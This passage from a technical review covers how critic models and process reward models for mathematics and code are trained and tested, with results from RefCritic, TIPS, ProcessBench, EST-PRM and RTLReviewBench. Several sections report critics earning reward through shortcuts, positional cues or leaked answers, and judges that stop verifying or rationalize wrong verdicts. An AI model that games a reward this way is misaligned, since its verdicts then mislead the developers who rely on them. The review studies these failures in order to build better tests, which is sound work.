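For mathematics, the correction check can provide cheaper supervision when used as a reward instead of a filter. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) first showed that a critic can give accurate verdicts without giving critiques that help a model revise its solutions. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 critiques that had passed a label-match filter. On problems from AIME 2025, a difficult American competition, the accuracy of its verdicts on whole solutions rose from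 51.8% to 80.6%. Yet when the original model revised its solutions using the fine-tuned model's critiques, its accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. Many critiques reached the right verdict by superficial or faulty reasoning, or restated the problem's requirements instead of saying what to fix.

Their reward for reinforcement learning has two parts:

R = R_verdict + λ × R_revision

R_verdict is 1 if the critic correctly says whether the solution is right. R_revision, weighted by λ, is the share of eight revisions that reach the right answer. It counts only when the solution was wrong and the critic said so. Generating revisions takes a lot of compute, so Tang, Xiang and colleagues trained for 600 steps with λ = 0 and then for 300 with λ = 1. As a control, they trained another critic with λ = 0 throughout.

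| Accuracy after revision | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Then verdict reward throughout | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Then verdict reward, with revision reward added | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The revision reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points over the control. Most of the improvement came from the verdict reward, partly because the model revises only the solutions that the critic rejects, so it revises fewer correct solutions when the critic's verdicts are more accurate.

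GRPO avoids a problem with using correction checks as filters, which is that a strong reviser can repair a solution whatever the critique says, so useless critiques can pass a fixed threshold. In GRPO, all eight critiques in a group are of the same solution and go to the same reviser. The reviser's ability therefore raises all eight rewards about equally, and subtracting the group's mean reward removes this shared increase. A critique gets a positive advantage only if it leads to more successful revisions than the group average.

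As with filters, a critique may earn the reward by giving away the answer. Tang, Xiang and colleagues screened the fine-tuning data for leaked answers, but their reward does not penalize such leaks.

Even so, their critics became good at finding errors without seeing any step labels in training. A separate model extracted from each critique the number of the step marked as wrong. On ProcessBench, the critic based on Qwen averaged an F1 of 68.0, up from 49.7 before training, and one based on a reasoning model reached 77.1, up from 68.8.

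### Step labels from an outcome-only reward

*RefCritic* still rewarded useful critiques in its second stage. Fan and colleagues showed in September 2026 that even this reward may be unnecessary. In their method, TIPS, the critic reasons about a solution, labels each step, and then judges whether the answer is right. The reward is 1 if that final judgment is correct and 0 if not. It does not depend on the step labels, but GRPO reinforces or discourages the entire output, including the reasoning and the labels.

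Training two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on 3,200 solutions raised average F1 on ProcessBench from 63.8 to 77.7 for the standard model and from 60.3 to 85.2 for the reasoning version. *SCAN*, which uses Monte Carlo step labels, reached 61.7 with the same standard model. Some of the reasoning version's 25-point gain may come from learning to finish in the required format, as happened with ThinkPRM, but the standard model had less of this to learn.

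This is surprising in view of everything above, since a reward with two outcomes is the easiest kind to earn by guessing. Fan and colleagues argue that a critic which examines the steps carefully will judge the answer correctly more often, so its way of reasoning earns more reward over many examples. They support this with an inequality from information theory:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

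The left side is the information that the critic's written reasoning Z contains about the true step labels Y, beyond what is already in its internal representation R of the problem and solution. On the right, the first term is the critic's uncertainty, before it writes anything, about whether the answer is right (D). The second is a penalty that grows with the critic's error rate P_e until P_e reaches 50%. The third is the uncertainty about D that would remain given all the true step labels.

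Suppose the three terms are 0.9, 0.47 (an error rate of 10%) and 0.2 bits. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.23 bits about the steps, which is very little compared with the 3.2 bits needed to name one of nine equally likely verdicts. The right side of the inequality can't exceed 1 bit, because D has only two values. A critic could also satisfy the inequality by solving the shirt problem again and writing "the answer should be 33, so something is wrong", because that is information about the steps too. The theory makes it plausible that the reasoning will concern the steps, but it doesn't show that the critic will find the right step.

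The experiments are more convincing evidence that TIPS does more than improve problem-solving. Fan and colleagues trained the standard model on ordinary problem-solving, and it did better than the TIPS version on two recent competitions but scored only 62.8 on ProcessBench. The critic also needed to write out its reasoning. Training raised F1 by 13.9 points when the critic reasoned first, but by only 0.7 when the prompt asked for labels alone. Earlier methods that learned step scores from outcome labels without written reasoning had reached at most 45.3 with the same model, even with 197,000 examples.

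The method worked less well outside mathematics. On a test of tool-using agents, the critics located the first error in 45% to 49% of cases, a gain of 2.5 to 5.4 points. An agent often fails because it didn't do something, such as look up a missing fact, so knowing that it failed is less helpful for finding the wrong step.

The outcome-only reward also failed with an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's judgments of the final answer improved rapidly, but its F1 on ProcessBench peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues think the model had found a shortcut for telling whether a solution was wrong without locating the error. A version that had first learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions improved on both measures and kept its gains. This suggests that an outcome-only reward mostly strengthens a model's existing habit of checking, and that a model without this habit may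 learn to judge solutions without developing it.

Judged by reward alone, training progressed steadily in both cases. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when final-answer accuracy levels off and the critic's responses start getting shorter. This method needs no step labels and limited the damage in their experiments.

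## Tests on held-out data that tell checking from guessing

Developers usually test a critic on examples held out from training. If they picked those examples at random from the same dataset, the test can't expose label imitation, because any cue that predicts the labels in the training examples predicts them just as well in the test examples.

Suppose a cue agrees with the error labels 90% of the time. On randomly held-out data, a critic that only follows the cue will match about 90% of the labels. A critic that checks every step and is right 85% of the time will match fewer, so the developer will wrongly prefer the critic that follows the cue. On solutions from another source, where the cue agrees with the labels only half the time, that critic's score will fall to 50%.

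Most critics probably do some of both. If a critic follows the cue on a share w of the steps and checks the rest, then

accuracy = w × c + (1 − w) × v

where c is how often the cue agrees with the labels and v is the accuracy of the checks. If c falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and v stays the same, accuracy falls by 0.4w, so a drop of 12 points would mean that the critic follows the cue on 30% of the steps. In practice v rarely stays the same, because new problems are often harder. Tests that edit one solution or one question are cleaner, since they can break a cue without making the check any harder.

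Zhang and colleagues, of the Qwen team, removed the parts of PRM800K that overlapped with their test set before training on the rest. This stops a model from remembering particular test problems, but it can still learn where errors usually fall and guess from that.

### Errors from new sources

A better test uses human-labeled errors from other problems, other models' solutions or other subjects. ProcessBench does some of this, because its solutions come from twelve models and its problems from four sources. The table shows the F1 on each source for PRMs that Zhang and colleagues trained on different labels.

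| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Monte Carlo (the team's own data) | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Model judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

A developer who tested only on GSM8K would have chosen the PRM in the second row, which did much worse than the human-label PRM on all the other test sets. The PRM in the first row came close to approving everything on Omni-MATH, where it accepted 95.0% of the right solutions and found 4.0% of the errors. Harder problems lowered every score, so a drop from left to right is weak evidence by itself. Comparing rows is more informative because all four PRMs started from the same model and were tested on the same problems.

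Testing a critic on a subject it wasn't trained on is a stronger test. Khalifa and colleagues trained ThinkPRM and a discriminative PRM only on mathematics, and ThinkPRM did better on physics and programming. Both used the same base model, so neither began with more knowledge of physics. The discriminative PRM also got substantially worse on physics when it had 32 solutions to choose from, although extra candidates should not hurt a scorer that can tell good solutions from bad ones. A discriminative PRM from the Qwen team also struggled on the programming problems, despite being trained on far more data.

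But the physics test has only 86 questions, so ThinkPRM's 8% lead amounts to about seven questions. Both tests measure how well a critic chooses answers, not whether it can locate errors. A critic that writes can solve the question itself and favor solutions that agree with its answer, while a discriminative PRM has no space to work out a solution. There is some evidence on locating errors in problems from an unfamiliar source. When Khalifa and colleagues made ThinkPRM keep rechecking its work, it beat the discriminative PRM by 15 points of F1 on 200 Omni-MATH problems from ProcessBench.

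The average F1 on ProcessBench has since risen from 56.5 for the human-label PRM in early 2025 to 85.2 for the better of Fan and colleagues' two critics in September 2026. But older open models wrote the solutions in ProcessBench, and developers have been comparing critics on it for nearly two years, so a high score is now weaker evidence that a critic can find errors in the work of current models.

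New test errors should also be natural ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve models as reviewers of Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. For each of 42 designs, the test included one bug that a language model had made by accident and one that a program had inserted by changing an operator or value. Together, the twelve models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs and 9 of 504 inserted ones. Mahmud suggests that inserted bugs are easier to catch because each changes a single visible word, while a natural bug sits in code that a model wrote to look right. If the same holds for mathematics, a critic's score on inserted errors will be too high, and training on inserted errors would raise it further.

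### Right answers reached by wrong steps

Solutions with a right answer and a faulty step directly test whether a critic only compares final answers. In the shirt example, one could change step 3 to "the tax is 10% of 40, which is 3" and step 4 to "the total is 33". The two mistakes in step 3 cancel out, so the final answer is still right. A critic that only compares answers will approve every step, while one that checks the steps should reject step 3.

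In early 2025, nearly all the open PRMs that Zhang and colleagues tested on ProcessBench found the error in fewer than half of such solutions. A low rate doesn't prove that a PRM was relying on the answer, since one that is weak at mathematics would miss these errors too. The earlier comparison with all flawed solutions suggested that four of the PRMs were relying on it, but only on the MATH problems.

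For critics that write out their critiques, the only evidence is individual cases. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes one from a pilot experiment, in which a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model reviewed another model's solution to a problem about the largest value of a ratio. The solution relied on a loosely supported claim that a straight-line sequence gives the maximum. The critic accepted this claim before doing any arithmetic and approved the solution. The final number was right, so an ordinary test would have counted the critic's verdict as correct. Because of cases like this, the study left mathematics with final-answer grading out of its main experiments.

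### Missing and swapped questions

Another approach is to hide something that a critic would need for a real check. By 2018, several groups working on natural language inference, where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, had trained classifiers on the second sentence alone. The classifiers did far better than chance because the people who wrote those sentences had left clues in the wording, such as a "not" in many of the contradictions. A good score on the full task therefore didn't show that a model had compared the two sentences.

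For critics, the equivalent is to remove the question and leave only the solution. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, did this with PRMs and other reward models that only output scores. They scored 32 solutions to each question, then changed the input in several ways and measured how far each score moved, in either direction:

- They removed the question.
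- They paired the solution with a different question.
- They replaced the numbers in the question with random ones.
- They removed the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

Removing the question changed the scores least, swapping questions changed them more, and altering the numbers changed them most. The process reward model (PRM) could also choose among solutions nearly as well without the question. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 64.4% on four mathematics tests with one answer per problem. When a small Skywork PRM chose among 16 solutions, the average was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it. Removing the first half of each solution lowered the average to 65.5%.

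Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a text is coherent and depend much less on understanding the problem. The results support this less strongly than they might seem to. Solutions often restate the question, so a model that isn't shown the question may still have most of the information in it. Many errors, such as a line stating that 30 + 4 is 35, are also visible without the question. And the PRM added only about two points in the first place, so removing the question could not reduce that gain by much.

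The effects of the other two changes to the question are evidence in the PRMs' favor. When the numbers in a question change, the old solution no longer answers it, so a model that checks the solution should change its score. These edits had larger effects than removing the question, which suggests that the models do compare the solution with the question when there is one. The study doesn't show whether the scores moved in the right direction, because it measured only the size of the change.

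In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) paired solutions from ProcessBench with unrelated questions and rescored them with two 7-billion-parameter PRMs. Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, as it should. The score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM hardly changed.

Part of the difference may come from the PRMs' training targets. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance that a solution succeeds, which is almost zero for a solution to the wrong problem. Qwen's PRM is trained to find the first wrong step, and each step of such a solution can be true on its own. Still, a critic that accepts the solution can't be comparing its steps with the question. Qwen's PRM is also one of the two that kept finding errors when the final answer was right, so doing well on one of these tests doesn't guarantee doing well on another.

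Tiwari and colleagues also inserted false assumptions into the reasoning. Qwen's PRM lowered the scores of many of these solutions by the full 1.0 but left many others almost unchanged. Skywork's scores fell less overall.

A better version of the missing-question test would use only errors that can't be detected without the question. Step 3 of the shirt solution is one, because its arithmetic is right and only the question establishes what the tax applies to. Without the question, a critic that checks should be unable to determine whether step 3 is wrong. If a critic's accuracy on many such steps stays well above chance, it must be using cues in the solution. Some of those cues may be legitimate, such as knowing that shops normally tax the reduced price. Neither study separated these errors from the rest or tested critics that write critiques.

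### Edits that should not change the verdict

The opposite kind of test changes how a solution looks but not whether it is right. A critic that checks should give the same verdict before and after. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) made three such edits to 4,687 solutions. They added steps that repeat or confirm earlier ones, reordered steps that don't depend on each other, and inserted words such as "clearly". A language model had put a mistake into the middle of about half of the solutions.

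The main measure is the correlation between a model's score and whether the solution is right, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The table lists this correlation for five PRMs and for Llama-3-8B, a general-purpose model prompted to judge each step.

| Model | Original | Added steps | Reordered steps | "Clearly" and similar words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* PRM | 0.381 | 0.253 | 0.229 | 0.370 |
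| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.345 | 0.399 | 0.419 |
| Skywork PRM | 0.412 | 0.364 | 0.297 | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek-Math PRM | 0.395 | 0.302 | 0.346 | 0.385 |
| RLHFlow PRM | 0.100 | 0.159 | 0.114 | 0.098 |
| Llama-3-8B as a critic | 0.340 | 0.330 | 0.326 | 0.334 |

Confident wording made little difference to any of the models. Tiwari and colleagues likewise found that rephrasing a solution or making it wordier changed most scores by less than 0.1. The PRMs in these two studies seem to depend more on the number and position of a solution's steps than on its style.

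The PRMs from *Math-Shepherd* and Skywork were the most sensitive to reordering. Shihab and colleagues attribute the lower correlations to random noise that the new order adds to the scores. However, they also report that the *Math-Shepherd* PRM's scores rose for flawed solutions but stayed about the same for correct ones. Random noise would have affected both groups alike, so this looks more like a bias in favor of flawed solutions.

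Reordering can also damage a solution. Three annotators reviewed a sample of 500 edited solutions and judged the reasoning invalid in 11.3% of the reordered ones, compared with 3.6% of those with added steps. Shihab and colleagues removed the solutions the annotators flagged, but some invalid ones probably remained among those that nobody reviewed. A PRM should score these lower, which could explain part of the lower correlation, but not why the *Math-Shepherd* PRM scored 32.8% of the reordered solutions more than 10% higher than before.

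Added steps can raise a score by simple arithmetic. If a PRM's score for a solution is the average over its k steps, and an edit adds m steps, the score changes by

change = m / (k + m) × (average of the new steps − average of the old steps)

Suppose a PRM gives the four steps of the shirt solution 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, which averages 0.575. Two lines that repeat step 2 are then added, and the PRM gives each of them 0.95. If the original steps keep their scores, the average rises to 0.70 although the mistake is still there, and the lowest score remains 0.2.

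Differences in method may explain an apparent conflict over the Qwen PRM. Shihab and colleagues found that added steps raised its score by more than 10% in 47.6% of cases, while Tiwari and colleagues found that extra words barely changed its score. Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score, which suits a PRM designed to find the first error, and they changed the wording instead of adding whole steps. The 10% threshold is also relative to the original score, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 counts. The PRM's sensitivity to added steps may therefore depend partly on how a developer combines the step scores.

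The prompted critic barely changed under any of the edits. It began below four of the PRMs but was ahead of two of them after reordering, so its stability isn't simply due to having no signal to lose, which probably explains the RLHFlow PRM's odd results. Perhaps a model that writes out a judgment is less sensitive to the layout of a solution. But this is one small model that nobody had trained as a critic, and training on synthetic critiques would teach it where errors usually fall. A developer could test whether that training introduces the sensitivity by running the same edits on a model before and after it.

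### Reading the reasons

The tests so far need only verdicts or scores. When a critic also writes a reason, someone can check whether that reason is true. Mahmud did this on a larger scale than most. The reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* were prompted general-purpose models that saw a specification and one circuit module, and had to call the module correct or buggy and give a reason. They judged whole modules instead of steps.

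The test included a correct module and a buggy one for each of the 114 specifications, so a reviewer that gave every module the same verdict would be wrong about half of them. GPT-4.1 rejected 98.2% of the buggy modules but also 58.8% of the correct ones. It judged both modules correctly for only 40.4% of the specifications, compared with 94.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

The twelve reviewers correctly rejected buggy modules 1,309 times. Two other language models then read the explanation for each rejection alongside the correct module and the output of the failed simulation, and a third settled disagreements. Of the explanations, 1,234 (94%) named the real defect, 50 described a defect that didn't exist, and 23 were too vague to check. The judges did not agree on the other two.

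Llama 3.3 70B accounts for much of the shortfall. It named the real defect in only 47 of its 84 correct rejections, while the other eleven reviewers did so in 97% of theirs. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both correctly rejected one module, but for a false reason. They objected to a construct that is legal in the language and never mentioned the actual fault, an incorrect reset.

Mahmud concludes that weaker reviewers' correct verdicts are often a by-product of rejecting everything. That seems right for Llama but not for GPT-4.1, which named the real defect in 103 of its 112 correct rejections. A high rate of false alarms is a good reason to read a critic's explanations, but it doesn't show that the correct verdicts were lucky, because a critic that objects far too often can still find the real defect.

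The audit seems fairly reliable. A person confirmed 48 of the 50 invented defects, and in a separate sample of 96 approved explanations, 94 strictly matched the real fault. The two main judges agreed on 93% of cases. Both favored models from their own company by up to 9 percentage points, so the final labels didn't depend on a single judge.

In the Verilog test, 6% of correct rejections lacked a sound reason, far below the share of flawed critiques in preference judging. Annotators found a rate of 19% for the step-level critic of Fan and colleagues, though from only 47 correct verdicts. The Verilog rate may be low partly because a circuit bug is easier to confirm than most objections to an essay, and because strong commercial models make up much of the test. Llama's result is a more relevant warning for developers of open critics, although other open models in the test did much better.

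*RTLReviewBench* also tests whether written reasoning influences the verdict. Three models that normally gave the verdict first became about 8 percentage points more accurate when they had to write the reason first. Telling them to trace the logic step by step didn't help while the verdict still came first, but the two changes together added 13 points. The models rejected far fewer correct modules but missed more bugs. GPT-4.1 accepted 8.8% of the buggy modules, up from 1.8%. When the verdict came first, some explanations contradicted it. Gemma 4 called one module correct, then worked through its logic and concluded that it was buggy. For these models, then, written reasoning does affect the verdict if it comes first.

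An audit can also look at how a critic reached its verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* sorts the reasoning of judges and critics into four types, which the shirt problem can illustrate:

- **Verification:** The judge does its own work, such as calculating 10% of 30 and comparing the result with step 3.
- **Shortcut:** It repeats or trusts what someone else wrote, for example "the reviewer confirmed the tax".
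- **Frame inheritance:** It accepts the solution's approach and checks only within it, for example by confirming that 10% of 40 is 4.
- **Rationalization:** It constructs an argument for the wrong verdict.

The judges assessed programs and visual puzzles, sometimes seeing only the author's side and sometimes also a critic's opinion. The table shows how often they verified the answer when their verdict was right. Each range covers a shorter and a longer version of the exchange.

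| Judge | Verified without a critic's opinion | Verified with a critic's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 98–100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The result for gpt-oss-20B is the most useful one for label imitation because the judge largely stopped checking while its F1 hardly changed. In the longer exchanges, its verification rate fell from 82% to 31% when a critic joined, but its F1 was 77.7 without the critic and 78.7 with it.

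The judges' mistakes also differed by task. On the visual puzzles, 89% to 100% of the wrong answers they approved involved frame inheritance. On programs, the two weaker judges mostly took shortcuts. Frame inheritance is the more worrying of the two for training critics, because a step-level critic has no other reviewer to copy but always sees the solution's own approach.

These percentages are less certain than those from the Verilog test. Claude Opus assigned all the labels, and no human checked a sample of them. On programs, each percentage is based on only 51 to 89 responses. The large difference for gpt-oss-20B would remain despite a fair amount of error, but small differences between judges might not.

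Reading critiques also has limits as a test. One judge in the study reviewed a program that accepted inputs it should have rejected. The judge traced the sample inputs, wrote a table with a tick beside every property and approved the program. In another case, a critic correctly pointed out that a program fails when its input is 0, and the judge responded with a table falsely stating that the program handles 0 separately. Both responses look like verification, and a hurried reader might accept them. Editing the solution or the question avoids this problem because it tests what the verdict depends on, regardless of how thorough the critique sounds. But edits can't reveal a false reason behind a verdict that responds to them correctly, so developers need both kinds of test.

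### A battery for the shirt problem

The following table applies these tests to the shirt solution and compares a critic that checks the steps with three that don't. The first rejects whichever step applies the second percentage. The second always names step 3. The third solves the problem itself, approves the solution if the answers match, and otherwise names the final step. Each entry is the number of the step that the critic names as the first wrong one.

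| Version of the problem | Checks the steps | Rejects the second percentage | Always names step 3 | Compares answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| The question has the shop tax the full $40 | No error | 3 | 3 | No error |
| Step 3 reads "10% of 40, which is 3" and the total is 33 | 3 | 3 | 3 | No error |
| Step 3 comes first | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| An extra line after step 2 repeats that the price is now 30 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
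| The question is about something else | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The smallest useful test is to run the first two rows and read the critic's reason. Each of the three faulty strategies fails at least one of these rows, because the solution is the same in both and whether step 3 is wrong depends only on the question. A critic that picks at random among the four steps and "no error" would get both right one time in 25. The remaining rows help identify which cue a critic is using. For example, a critic that fails only when step 3 moves, or when an extra line changes its number, is probably relying on position. For the last row, the prompt has to state that a solution to the wrong problem is wrong from its first step.

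In the original version, the critic's explanation should also mention that the tax applies to the reduced price. The explanation "10% of 40 is not 4" fails even though the verdict is right. The person or model reading the explanation should have the question and a correct solution, as the judges in the Verilog audit did.

One problem is too few to evaluate a critic, so a developer would need several hundred, from more than one subject and with natural mistakes where possible. It makes sense to count a problem as passed only if the critic gets every version right, as Mahmud did with pairs of modules. People should check the edited versions, since even careful reordering broke about one solution in nine in *EST-PRM*. The edited problems must also stay out of the training data. A critic trained on hundreds of them could learn that an unusual sentence about tax in the question means "no error",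 and the test would then have the same flaw as a random split.
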